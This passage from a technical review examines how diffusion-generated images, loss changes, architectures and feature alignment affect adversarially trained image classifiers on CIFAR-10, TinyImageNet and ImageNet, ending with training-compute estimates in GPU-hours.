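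The most likely explanation is that extra images already provide most of the benefit of augmentation. Augmentation makes repetitions of the same image less alike, but with a large pool of images, each one is already repeated less often, and in the 2023 comparison there was almost no robust overfitting left to prevent. This would also explain why CutMix adds less alongside photographs, which don't depend on the quality of a generator.

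However, Rebuffi's group changed other settings when it added images. It doubled the batch size and the number of epochs, used a different learning-rate schedule, and shortened the weight average by lowering τ from 0.999 to 0.995. CutMix had worked best with a long average, so the shorter average alone may have removed some of CutMix's benefit.

A fairly small experiment could distinguish between these explanations by using the PyTorch program to train a WRN-28-10 with and without CutMix on three training sets: the originals alone, the originals with a million DDPM images, and the originals with a million EDM images. All other settings, including τ, would stay the same. If CutMix did not add its usual three points on the originals alone, the implementation would be the likely cause. If it helped there and with DDPM images but not with EDM images, the choice of generator would matter. If its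 benefit disappeared with both generators, the generated images would have replaced that benefit.

Three runs per setting (18 in total) would be enough to detect a half-point difference if the spread is again about 0.12. Adding smaller pools of perhaps 50,000 and 200,000 images would show whether the benefit of CutMix shrinks gradually as the pool grows. The larger network would need a separate test, since that is where CutMix still seemed to help on CIFAR-10.

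### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. It would be especially useful for vision transformers, which hold the latest CIFAR-10 records and usually get heavier augmentation in ordinary training. For example, *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) describes a modern CIFAR setup that combines AutoAugment, CutMix and label smoothing, without adversarial training.

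Recent work that trains robust transformers on diffusion images mostly doesn't study augmentation. Huang and colleagues vary the training loss, the network and the number of generated images, so their results don't show what heavier augmentation would do. *LipShiFT* (2025) trains a transformer with certified robustness using five million EDM images and only pad-and-crop augmentation. This shows that such a network can train without heavy augmentation, but not that omitting it is best.

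The closest experiment to the missing one measures robustness to natural corruptions such as blur and noise, not to attacks. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* tests a million EDM images with and without TrivialAugment, which applies a randomly chosen change to each image. On CIFAR-100, the generated images raised accuracy on corrupted pictures by 3.1 points without TrivialAugment and by 1.2 points with it. They raised clean accuracy by 2.8 points without it and by 0.4 with it. Augmentation and generated images thus partly replace each other here too, but augmentation helps far more. TrivialAugment alone added 17 points on corrupted pictures, over five times the gain from generated images alone. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, by contrast, a million DDPM images added about twice as much robust accuracy as CutMix.

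## Experiments that keep the images and change the rest

Wang and colleagues released their generated CIFAR-10 images in pools of 1, 20 and 50 million, and several groups have since trained on them with other losses and networks. Because the images stay the same, these experiments show how much the rest of the training method matters. Most of the changes have added less than one percentage point of robust accuracy, compared with nine points for the first million generated images. As with data augmentation, the gains tend to be smaller when there are more images.

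### Batch size, label smoothing and β

Researchers usually train on batches of 128 or 256 images when they have no generated data, but larger batches worked better with five million generated images. In a sweep by Wang and colleagues, the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 rose from 63.90% with batches of 128 to 65.21% with 512 and 65.50% with 2,048.

This is a little surprising, because for a fixed number of epochs, batches of 2,048 allow only a sixteenth as many weight updates as batches of 128. One plausible reason is that small batches make the updates noisier, which may limit overfitting on a small dataset but helps less when images rarely repeat. Longer weight averaging may also explain part of the gain. With τ = 0.995, the average covers roughly the last 200 updates whatever the batch size, which is half an epoch of images with batches of 128 and eight epochs with batches of 2,048. The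 group kept the initial learning rate at 0.2 throughout, and notes that a different batch size might be best if the rate were scaled with it.

The accuracies in this sweep are hard to compare with the group's other results. In the experiments on the share of real images, the same network, trained on the same pool with batches of 512, reached only 64.05% and 64.25%, about a point lower than in this sweep. Some setting, perhaps the length of training, must have differed.

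The group tested label smoothing with a million images. Smoothing of 0.1 raised robust accuracy from 62.83% to 63.35% and clean accuracy from 90.40% to 91.12%. Smoothing of 0.2 worked about as well, but 0.4 did not improve robust accuracy. The transformer ViT-B/2 still benefited at 0.4. Wu and colleagues got between 70.88% and 71.07% with every setting from 0.1 to 0.4, compared with 70.52% without smoothing.

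Both groups also varied β, the weight on the stability term in TRADES:

| β | WRN-28-10, clean | WRN-28-10, robust | ViT-B/2, clean | ViT-B/2, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.46% | 62.32% | 95.21% | 71.22% |
| 3 | 91.83% | 63.03% | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| 4 | 91.30% | 63.11% | 94.07% | 71.06% |
| 5 | 91.12% | 63.35% | 93.39% | 70.98% |
| 6 | 90.77% | 63.23% | 93.07% | 70.69% |
| 7 | 90.39% | 63.29% | – | – |
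| 8 | 90.25% | 63.19% | – | – |

For the WRN-28-10, raising β above 5 lowers clean accuracy without improving robustness. Raising it from 3 to 5 adds only 0.3 points of robust accuracy. In the original TRADES experiments, which used a small network and no extra images, raising β from 1 to 5 added almost 6 points.

Lowering β from 5 to 2 raises the transformer's clean accuracy by 1.8 points and slightly raises its robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues conclude that the best β depends on the architecture. But their networks trained on 50 million images for 2,000 epochs, while the WRN-28-10 in the table trained on one million for 400. The extra data could also explain why a lower β works, and neither group reports a sweep that would separate the two explanations.

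### A modified TRADES loss

The improved Kullback–Leibler (IKL) loss of 2024 changes the stability term itself. Let z be the network's raw class scores for a clean image, z′ its scores for the attacked version, and p the probabilities computed from z. Differentiating the Kullback–Leibler divergence shows that it affects the two sets of scores in different ways. It pulls z′ toward the clean predictions, just as the ordinary classification loss would if those predictions were the labels. Its effect on z is the same as that of a weighted squared error,

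$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{j,k} p_j\, p_k \big[(z_j - z_k) - (z'_j - z'_k)\big]^2$$

with z′ and the weights p held fixed. This term compares how far apart the network places each pair of classes before and after the attack. IKL removes the asymmetry, so the squared error acts on both sets of scores. It also brings in information about each class as a whole, to make predictions within a class more consistent.

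Huang and colleagues compare the IKL loss with the standard loss. With 20 million generated images and 2,400 epochs, IKL raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 67.31% to 67.75%. Clean accuracy fell from 92.44% to 92.16%, and accuracy under an ℓ2 attack, which was not used in training, fell from 70.25% to 69.61%. Without generated images, IKL raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-34-10 by 1.9 points and its clean accuracy by 0.7 points. The loss therefore seems to help mainly when images are scarce.

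### A redesigned residual network

Wide residual networks date from 2016 and were not designed for adversarial training. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained many variants on ImageNet to find a better design, then tested the resulting design rules on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

One rule is about the ratio of width to depth. Each stage of a residual network has a width, which is its number of feature channels, and a depth, which is its number of blocks. The group randomly sampled networks with three to six stages and averaged each network's width-to-depth ratio over all stages except the last. The most robust networks had averages between 7.5 and 13.5. The standard WRN-70-16 has an average of about 35, so it would have to be deeper and narrower to follow the rule.

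The group also recommends smooth activation functions and squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which average each feature channel over the whole image and use the averages to rescale the channels. Earlier work found that these blocks made CIFAR-10 networks less robust. Peng and colleagues traced this to the factor by which the block compresses the channel averages before computing the new scales. The network became more robust as they reduced the compression.

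With a million of Wang's images, the redesign raised the robust accuracy of WRN-70-16 from 65.02% to 66.33% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.77% to 38.73% on CIFAR-100. But these baselines are lower than the 65.54% and 38.69% that Wang and colleagues reached with the standard network and a million images. Compared with those figures, the gain is 0.79 points on CIFAR-10 and only 0.04 on CIFAR-100.

With 50 million images, the redesigned network reached 71.07% on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.69% for the standard one. (The project's README, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, gives 71.09%.) The gain may be small partly because Wang's networks already used a smooth activation function, which left less room for the redesign to improve them than older networks.

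### A transformer on the same 50 million images

Transformers lead the robustness leaderboard on ImageNet, but until 2025 they trailed residual networks on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues suspected that the cause was a lack of data, since transformers tend to overfit small datasets. They trained a standard ViT-B/2, which divides each CIFAR-10 image into 256 patches, on Wang's 50 million images. After 2,000 epochs it reached 71.31% robust accuracy and 94.35% clean accuracy, compared with 70.69% and 93.25% for WRN-70-16. The ViT-B/2 has 85 million parameters, less than a third as many as WRN-70-16, and needs 44% less computation per image.

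They kept most of the 2023 recipe, including the ten-step attack, weight averaging and the 20% share of real images. Besides changing the network, they set β to 3 and label smoothing to 0.4, dropped early stopping, and switched to the Lion optimizer. Lion keeps a running average of the gradients but uses only its sign, so every weight moves by the same amount at each step.

The group tested whether Lion alone explained the improvement. A WRN-28-10 reached 67.42% with Lion, barely more than its 67.31% with SGD. But ViT-B/2 needed Lion. With SGD it reached only 75.06% clean accuracy, and the group gives no robust accuracy for that run. They had copied the SGD learning rate from the residual networks, so SGD might have done better with more tuning.

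At β = 5 and label smoothing of 0.1, the values Wang's group used, ViT-B/2 reached 71.07% robust accuracy and 93.03% clean accuracy. It was still 0.4 points more robust than WRN-70-16, but had slightly lower clean accuracy. The clean-accuracy lead it had at a lower β therefore came from that setting, which did not reduce its robustness. On CIFAR-100, with β = 5, ViT-B/2 led WRN-70-16 by 2.7 points in clean accuracy but by only 0.07 points, or seven images, in robust accuracy.

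ViT-B/2 also kept improving with longer training, reaching 72.52% after 6,000 epochs.

In the same paper, Wu and colleagues tested how much the original images still add when the generated pool is large. They trained ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs with different shares of original images and measured its accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. Accuracy was 73.56% with no originals, 73.77% with 10% and 73.52% with 20%, then fell steadily to 71.29% with 50%. The differences among the first three results are small enough to be chance. In 2021, adding originals to a million DDPM images had raised accuracy by 2.3 points, but adding them to 50 million EDM images seems to make almost no difference.

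Trained on the original images alone, the transformer ended with 56.85% robust accuracy and only 77.16% clean accuracy. A WRN-28-10 trained without generated images ended with about 46% robust accuracy under the same attack and 82% clean accuracy. The transformer's main problem without extra images was therefore low clean accuracy, since it was no less robust than a residual network stopped at its peak.

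### Using the generator's features as a target

A diffusion model has to work out what an image shows in order to remove noise from it, so its internal features may be useful for classification. Huang and colleagues use them to guide adversarial training, a method they call diffusion representation alignment. The EDM network that produced the images stays frozen. For each training image, real or generated, the program does the following:

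1. It adds a little random noise to the clean image and runs the result, along with the image's label, through EDM. It records the activations in the middle of the network and averages them over all positions in the image.
2. It attacks the image as usual and records the classifier's features for the attacked version, just before the final classification layer.
3. A small three-layer network, the projection head, converts the classifier's features into the same form as EDM's. It trains along with the classifier.
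4. The program computes the cosine similarity between the two sets of features, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and rewards the classifier for a high value.

The full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{TRADES}} - \lambda \cos\big(g(h(x')),\; d(x+n;\, \sigma,\, y)\big)$$

where x is the clean image, x′ the attacked version, n the added noise and y the label. The functions h, g and d give the classifier's features, the projection head's output and EDM's features. The noise level is σ = 0.1 and the weight is λ = 1.2. For pools larger than a million images, the group also computes the similarity at a second, randomly chosen noise level and averages the two.

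The target comes from the clean image and the classifier's features come from the attacked one, so the classifier has to learn features that the attack cannot easily change. TRADES also trains the classifier to make stable predictions, but here the target comes from another network. The projection head and EDM are not needed after training, so the finished classifier runs as fast as before. Training on CIFAR-10 takes about 4% longer.

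The table gives accuracies without and with alignment. The last column is for an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5, which the networks were not trained against.

| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Clean | Robust, ℓ∞ | Robust, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | None | 200 | 84.62% → 89.18% | 55.27% → 57.71% | 62.28% → 66.10% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 91.12% → 92.32% | 63.35% → 64.09% | 66.70% → 69.19% |
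| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44% → 93.17% | 67.31% → 67.86% | 70.25% → 71.77% |
| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 500 | 92.21% → 93.26% | 66.41% → 67.68% | 70.08% → 72.52% |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 2,000 | 94.35% → 95.13% | 71.31% → 72.03% | 72.00% → 73.68% |

Alignment improves every figure, with its results averaged over three runs. For ViT-B/2 with 50 million images, it raises robust accuracy by 0.72 points, four times the spread between runs. Training the same network for three times as long gave a larger gain of 1.21 points but took far more compute. Alignment consistently helps more against the ℓ2 attack than against the training attack. IKL and the redesigned residual network instead increased robustness to the training attack and reduced robustness to the ℓ2 attack.

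### What makes a good target

On CIFAR-10, aligning with a network trained to classify noisy images worked worse than no alignment (62.62% robust accuracy with a million images). Huang and colleagues gave this classifier the same encoder and amount of noise as EDM, and it was about as accurate as a simple classifier built on EDM's features, so poor classification was not the cause. But aligning with it made the network being trained more sensitive to fine detail in the image, which attacks often exploit, while aligning with EDM's features made that network less sensitive overall.

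On ImageNet, the group tried features from three other image encoders, DINOv3, CLIP and MAE, as targets. Training collapsed within a few epochs each time, even after they cut λ to 0.1. MAE learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, so learning to reconstruct images is apparently not enough to make an encoder's features a good target. The group thinks that learning to remove noise is what matters. The collapse is weaker evidence for this than the CIFAR-10 experiment, because it shows that these targets conflicted with adversarial training but not why.

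The features can come from a diffusion model other than the one that generated the images. Features from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general text-to-image model, gave 63.60%, slightly better than no alignment but below the 64.09% with EDM. However, Stable Diffusion was trained on a huge collection of outside images, so using it amounts to using external data. Noise levels (σ) from 0.05 to 0.5 gave similar results, between 63.91% and 64.30%.

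The group also tried turning the diffusion model into a classifier by adding a classification layer to its encoder and adversarially training both. Without generated images, this gave 55.76% robust accuracy, about two points less than alignment with a WRN-34-10. Each epoch took 35% longer than in ordinary adversarial training.

### How images and features change the network

Generated images and the generator's features come from the same model, so they might teach a classifier the same things. Huang and colleagues looked for differences in how trained classifiers use their own features. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these features vary most, and kept only the top few. The table shows how many directions a WRN-28-10 needed to recover 99% of its clean accuracy and how many gave the highest robust accuracy.

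| Training | Directions for 99% of clean accuracy | Directions for highest robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 14 | 9 |
| Originals and alignment | 42 | 22 |
| Generated images | 11 | 11 |
| Generated images and alignment | 15 | 23 |

Training with generated images concentrates the information needed for clean accuracy in slightly fewer directions. Alignment spreads that information over more directions and roughly doubles the number that are useful under attack. The group concludes that the two methods complement each other.

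The evidence for alignment is stronger than the evidence for generated images. The drop from 14 directions to 11 is small, and the group does not report how much results vary between runs. The number also could not fall much further, since ten equally separated classes already take up nine directions.

A second measurement, made with a sparse autoencoder, gave similar results. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild another network's features from a small number of entries in a large learned dictionary. Both generated images and alignment made the classifier's features easier to rebuild, but only alignment made the entries used for a single image point in more distinct directions.

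The benefits of alignment and generated images appear to overlap. Alignment raised robust accuracy by over three times as much without generated images as with a million of them, although the two comparisons used slightly different networks.

### Classifying directly from frozen features

If a diffusion model's features already resist attacks, a classifier could use them directly, without adversarial training. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) add noise to an image, run it through a frozen unconditional DDPM, and take the features from one block of the network. They train only a small classifier on these features, consisting of a single linear or attention layer. Training takes very little compute because it runs for 20 epochs on unattacked images.

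The attention classifiers got 46% to 56% of CIFAR-10 test images right under AutoAttack and had clean accuracies of 71% to 81%. The linear classifiers got only 4% or 5% right under AutoAttack. Yagoda and colleagues acknowledge that the method falls short of the best adversarially trained networks and present it as an alternative that takes less compute.

Even these figures are too favorable. The best attention classifier scored 56% under AutoAttack but 44% under APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD. AutoAttack includes APGD, so it should lower the score at least as much. The likely cause of the discrepancy is the random noise, which changes each time the classifier runs, so an attack that works on one run may fail on the next.

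Huang and colleagues retested one of the attention classifiers with an attack that averages over many draws of the noise, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 46.0% to 17.3%. They also fixed the noise in a linear classifier built on EDM's features to remove its randomness. This classifier withstood very small changes better than an ordinary network, but was still far less robust than an adversarially trained one.

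## Experiments on larger images: TinyImageNet and ImageNet

Almost all the experiments described so far used images of 32 by 32 pixels. On larger images, diffusion-generated data still makes adversarially trained classifiers more robust, but the gains are smaller unless the generator was trained on more than the benchmark's own training set. For ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labeled photographs in 1,000 classes, researchers can instead train on a billion real photographs from the web.

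### Why larger images are harder

TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with the images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. It has 100,000 training and 10,000 test images in 200 classes. Classifiers for the full ImageNet usually take images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 150,528 pixel values each, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image.

Each PGD step takes more compute on larger images, so ImageNet researchers often train with three steps instead of ten. They also use a smaller attack limit, ε = 4/255.

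Generating larger images is harder too. Wang and colleagues used 40 sampling steps for TinyImageNet, twice as many as for CIFAR-10. Many generators for ImageNet-sized images are latent diffusion models, which denoise a compressed version of the image and then expand it. The generator also has fewer training images per class to learn from, about 1,280 in ImageNet and 500 in TinyImageNet, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10.

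ImageNet is nevertheless large in total, so a given number of generated images adds proportionally less to it. Wang's 50 million generated CIFAR-10 images are a thousand for each original training image. Matching that ratio on ImageNet would take 1.28 billion generated images.

The Gaussian model of Schmidt's group suggests that ImageNet needs extra data no less than CIFAR-10 does. In the model, the number of examples needed for robustness grows with ε²√d, where ε is the attack limit and d is the number of pixel values. Going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet multiplies √d by seven, and halving the attack limit divides ε² by four, so the requirement rises by a factor of 1.75, while the number of images per class falls to about a quarter. This is a rough guide at best, because neighboring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, whereas the noise in the model is independent in every coordinate.

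### TinyImageNet and what the generator learned from

The table shows results for four WRN-28-10 networks on TinyImageNet with an attack limit of 8/255. Gowal's group trained the first and third, and Wang's group trained the other two.

| Generated images | Generator's training data | Real share | Batch size and epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 512, 400 | 51.56% | 21.56% |
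| 1 million, EDM | TinyImageNet | 40% | 512, 400 | 53.62% | 23.40% |
| 1 million, DDPM | ImageNet | 30% | 1,024, 800 | 60.95% | 26.66% |
| 1 million, EDM | ImageNet | 20% | 512, 400 | 65.19% | 31.30% |

A million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet added just 1.84 points of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which also has 500 training images per class, a million EDM images added about seven points to the same architecture, so the small number of images per class can't fully explain the smaller gain on TinyImageNet. TinyImageNet has twice as many classes and its images have four times as many pixels, so the generated images were probably worse. Wang and colleagues don't report an FID for them to confirm this.

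With an EDM trained on all of ImageNet, the gain was 9.74 points, more than five times as large. But this generator had learned from much more data than TinyImageNet's training set. ImageNet has about 256,000 human-labeled photographs in TinyImageNet's 200 classes, two and a half times as many as TinyImageNet, and about a million more in the other 800 classes.

The 31.30% result therefore relies on external data, even though the classifier never trained directly on outside photographs. Wang's group acknowledges this, naming TinyImageNet as the exception to its rule of training generators only on the benchmark's own images. The generated images contain new information, so it is unsurprising that they help. The result shows that a generator can pass on what it learned from a larger dataset, but only the 1.84-point gain is evidence that a generator can get more out of the benchmark's own images.

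The 7.9-point difference between the two EDM results doesn't isolate the value of the outside photographs, because the share of real images also changed, from 40% to 20%, and Wang's group trained one generator itself but used a published one for ImageNet. An obvious additional comparison would be to train the classifier on the real ImageNet photographs of the 200 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. If that worked as well, anyone who has ImageNet could skip the generator and the heavy computation it requires.

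Because TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, some of its test images could be among the photographs that the ImageNet generator was trained on. Wang and colleagues don't mention checking for this. Any overlap could make the 31.30% too high, but not by much unless the generator reproduced those images fairly closely.

Both ImageNet generators were class-conditional, so unlike the DDPM results on CIFAR-10, these results did not depend on pseudo-labels from a classifier. EDM images still gave 4.64 points more robust accuracy than DDPM images, even though the EDM run used half the batch size and half as many epochs. The runs also differed in their share of real images and their training code, but neither factor had nearly as large an effect on CIFAR-10. This comparison is some of the better evidence that improved images, and not just improved labels, make classifiers more robust.

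For a specialized collection, such as a hospital's scans, the 1.84-point gain is probably the more relevant figure. A generator trained on a much larger set of similar images would be more promising, but often none exists. A general text-to-image model is trained on a huge number of photographs, but it may not generate scans well.

### Four million generated images on ImageNet

Huang and colleagues tested generated data on the full ImageNet. They made four million images of 256 by 256 pixels with LightningDiT, a latent diffusion model. They then trained ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer with patches 16 pixels wide, each with and without these images. Both classifiers started from weights pretrained with DINOv3, a method for learning from unlabeled images. Training lasted 100 epochs and used TRADES with β = 10.

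| Network | Generated images | Clean | Robust, ℓ∞, 2/255 | Robust, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Robust, ℓ2, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 71.91% | 61.31% | 49.40% | 40.01% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40% | 65.26% | 54.34% | 43.54% |
| ViT-B/16 | None | 73.75% | 63.22% | 51.62% | 53.26% |
| ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.67% | 65.65% | 54.88% | 50.75% |

Under the attack used in training, generated images added 4.94 points for ConvNeXt-B and 3.26 for ViT-B/16. Each figure is an average over three runs. The spread at this attack limit was at most 0.44 points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

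These gains are smaller than the nine points that a million generated images added on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet pool was also smaller relative to its dataset, since four million images are about three per original, compared with 20 per original for a million on CIFAR-10. In Wang's sweep on CIFAR-10, pools with two and four generated images per original added 4.5 and 5.5 points. The ImageNet gains are close to that, despite the different networks, attack limit and starting weights. The small pool may therefore explain much of the difference in gains, in which case many more images would help further.

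Some of the gain could also come from reduced robust overfitting. If an epoch here means 1.28 million images, the networks trained without generated data saw each photograph 100 times. On CIFAR-10, accuracy began to fall after fewer uses than that, and Rice's group found an even larger drop on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues don't say whether their ImageNet figures come from the best checkpoint or the last one. They also don't give the share of real images in these runs, which makes it hard to work out how often each image was used.

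The ℓ2 results are less encouraging. Neither network was trained against ℓ2 attacks. With generated images, ConvNeXt-B became 3.5 points more robust to them, but ViT-B/16 became 2.5 points less robust, even though it became more robust to the attack it was trained on. The drop is probably real, since the spread between ViT-B/16 runs was 1.03 points with generated images and 0.23 without them.

It's unclear why this happened only to the transformer. ViT-B/2 did well under ℓ2 attack on CIFAR-10, so transformers don't always respond this way. Aligning the classifier's features with LightningDiT's removed the problem. With alignment, the transformer's ℓ2 accuracy was 55.41% without generated images and 55.81% with them.

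Alignment also raised accuracy under the training attack, but less than the generated images did. ConvNeXt-B reached 51.77% with alignment alone, 54.34% with generated images alone and 56.42% with both. For ViT-B/16, the corresponding figures were 52.95%, 54.88% and 55.53%.

### Pretrained weights and training from scratch

DINOv3 learned from a very large collection of images outside ImageNet. Both networks in each of Huang's comparisons started from the same weights, so pretraining doesn't explain the difference between them. But their accuracies, unlike the CIFAR-10 records, depend on external data.

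Huang's group also trained a ViT-B/16 from scratch, apparently with the same generated images, since the paper compares it with the pretrained network that used them. The network trained from scratch reached 70.69% clean accuracy and 48.06% robust accuracy, compared with 74.67% and 54.88% for the pretrained one. Pretraining added almost seven points of robust accuracy, about twice as much as the generated images had added to the pretrained transformer. Even without generated images, the pretrained transformer reached 51.62% robust accuracy, more than the one trained from scratch with them.

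Huang and colleagues do not report results for a model trained from scratch without generated images. That baseline is needed to test, on ImageNet, the original claim that a generator trained on the benchmark's images can improve a classifier trained only on those images.

As a rough substitute, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a ViT-B/16 from scratch on ImageNet's real images alone. It reached 75.5% clean accuracy and 54.5% under a 20-step PGD attack. PGD is weaker than AutoAttack, which would give a lower figure, so the 54.5% isn't directly comparable with Huang's 48.06%. But the clean accuracy is almost five points higher than Huang's.

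The two recipes differ in several ways. Wang, Li and colleagues trained for 200 epochs with a weak attack and then 20 with a stronger one, and used heavy augmentation, including RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix. They used the ordinary adversarial training loss, whereas Huang's TRADES loss with β = 10 gives up some clean accuracy for stability. Still, the comparison suggests that Huang's network trained from scratch was far from the best achievable with real images, so its 48.06% is weak evidence of how useful generated images are.

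The choice of architecture also matters. Singh, Croce and Hein, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, note that most research on adversarial training had used small datasets and residual networks. They developed a training scheme for newer architectures and tested ConvNeXt and ViT networks with a convolutional stem, a few convolution layers that process the image before the main network. Wang, Li and colleagues report that these networks were the most robust across different kinds of attack up to that time. To show what generated images contribute on ImageNet, an experiment therefore needs a baseline with the same architecture and starting weights.

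### A billion real photographs instead

At 32 by 32 pixels, the main source of extra photographs was a collection that its creators later withdrew. Much bigger collections now exist for larger images. Wang, Li and colleagues used DataComp-1B, which has about 1.3 billion captioned images filtered from 12.8 billion candidates. That is about a thousand images for each ImageNet training image, which by coincidence is almost exactly the ratio that Wang's 2023 group used when generating images for CIFAR-10.

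Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so the group changed the training objective. A text encoder from an existing image-and-text model, with its weights fixed, turns each caption into a list of numbers. The image network learns to produce a similar list for the caption's picture and dissimilar lists for the other pictures in the batch. The attack changes each picture to make this matching fail, and the network trains on the changed pictures. The same text encoder can turn class names into a classifier.

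Running PGD on a billion full-size images would take an enormous amount of computation. The group's method, AdvXL, therefore has two stages. In the default version, the network first trains for a long time on images reduced to 112 by 112 pixels, with a single PGD step. It then trains briefly on images of 224 by 224 pixels, with three steps.

The group tested this shortcut with ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. The table compares full-size images in the first stage with three ways of reducing the computation to a quarter. All four networks had the same second stage on full-size images.

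| First stage | Relative computation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size images | 1 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| Images shrunk to 112 by 112 | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| One block of the image kept | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| Random patches kept | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |

Shrinking the images lowered robust accuracy by only two points. The second stage was essential, because without it the network trained on shrunken images reached only 39.3%. Using three PGD steps in the first stage instead of one doubled the computation and left robust accuracy at 52.5%. In the second stage, however, three steps gave 1.9 points more than one.

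This shortcut doesn't require real photographs. It could also make large sets of generated images more practical, particularly if the generator only had to produce small images for the first stage.

Wang, Li and colleagues trained their largest network, ViT-g/14, on billions of image presentations at 84 by 84 pixels, followed by 38.4 million at 224 and 6.4 million at 336. The network, which has about a billion parameters, reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy, 11.4 points above the previous ImageNet record.

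The network was also robust to attacks it had not trained against. Its accuracy was 70.4% under ℓ2 attack, nearly the same as under the training attack, and 46.7% under ℓ1 attack, which limits the sum of all the changes. These were 14.2 and 12.9 points above the best earlier results for networks trained only against ℓ∞ changes. The results contrast sharply with those of Huang's transformer, but the networks differ greatly in size and training, so the comparison doesn't show that training on real photographs protects more broadly than training on generated ones.

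The 11.4-point gain cannbe credited to the photographs alone, because AdvXL also trained for much longer and used a network with about five times as many parameters as the largest earlier ones, which had about 200 million. A fair comparison would train one copy of a network on real images and another on the same number of generated images, for the same time.

More real data also seems to help classifiers without adversarial training, but too little to replace it. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Each tenfold increase in data lowered the attacks' success rate by about 3.2% on average. At that rate, the thousandfold increase from ImageNet to DataComp-1B would lower it by only about 10%. The tests used random changes, masks, image damage and changes of style, which are all milder than an attack that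 follows the network's gradients.

### The 2025 result with synthetic data

Synthetic images have since matched the web-scale result. In October 2025, Wu, Huang and colleagues reported 71.54% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, half a point above AdvXL. RobustBench tests ImageNet networks on 5,000 images, so the difference is 27 images. Sampling alone would typically move a result at this level by about 0.6 points, so the two are effectively tied.

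The result improves the outlook for generated data on large images. Wu, Huang and colleagues describe the improvements from earlier attempts as limited, which fits the gains of three to five points in Huang's experiments. They credit their own result to both more synthetic data and larger networks. As with the CIFAR-10 records, the effects of the two can't be separated in the headline figure, and the comparison with AdvXL is between whole training recipes.

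They also ran into overfitting, a problem that large generated pools had seemed to solve. The loss began to oscillate during training, which led to the overfitting, and they had to develop ways to limit it. The protection seen on CIFAR-10 evidently doesn't carry over automatically to ImageNet, so anyone training at this scale should still monitor robust accuracy on held-out real images and keep the best checkpoint.

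## What the recipes cost and how far they can be reproduced

Repeating the 2023 CIFAR-10 record would take about 3,100 GPU-hours on the A100, a common data-center processor. Repeating the 2024 record would take roughly seven times as long. Most of this time goes into adversarial training rather than generating images. Most records are based on a single training run, mainly because of the computing time required.

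### Why one adversarial step costs nine ordinary ones

Bartoldson and colleagues measure training compute in forward passes, each of which runs a batch of images through the network once. An ordinary training step needs one forward pass and one backward pass. For every layer, the backward pass calculates how the loss changes with the layer's input and with its weights. Each of these two calculations takes about as much compute as a forward pass, so the whole step counts as three forward passes.

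An adversarial training step with a ten-step PGD attack and the TRADES loss costs 27:

| Part of the step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Predictions for the clean images, which the attack needs | 1 |
| Ten attack steps, each with a forward pass and a backward pass to the image | 20 |
| Forward passes on the clean and attacked images for the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass through both sets of images to update the weights | 4 |
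| Total | 27 |

An attack step takes only as much compute as two forward passes, because it changes the image and doesn't need gradients for the weights. PyTorch's operation counter also gave a total equivalent to 27 forward passes, nine times the compute of an ordinary training step. Reusing the predictions on clean images could save one pass.

With K attack steps, the total is 2K + 7 forward passes. For the three-step attack that Huang and colleagues use on ImageNet, that is 13 passes, equivalent to a little over four ordinary steps. Even a one-step attack requires nine passes, equivalent to three ordinary steps.

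Generated images don't change this count or the length of an epoch, but they increase total compute by making it worthwhile to train for thousands of epochs.

### The 2023 runs in GPU-hours

Wang and colleagues published the time per epoch but no totals, so the totals here are calculations from their timings. Their WRN-70-16 took 9.93 minutes per epoch on eight A100s. For 2,000 epochs, this gives

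$$\frac{2{,}000 \times 9.93 \times 8}{60} \approx 2{,}650 \text{ GPU-hours},$$

or two weeks of continuous training on the eight processors. Generating five million images took 10.92 hours on four A100s, about 0.03 seconds of GPU time per image. At that speed, 50 million images take another 440 GPU-hours, about 14% of the combined total.

The same calculation for WRN-28-10, at 3.45 minutes per epoch on four A100s, gives much smaller totals:

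| Network | Pool | Epochs | Training, GPU-hours | Generating images, GPU-hours | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 90 | 44 | 63.35% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 550 | 175 | 67.31% |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 400 | 530 | 44 | 65.54% |
| WRN-70-16 | 5 million | 800 | 1,060 | 44 | 67.92% |
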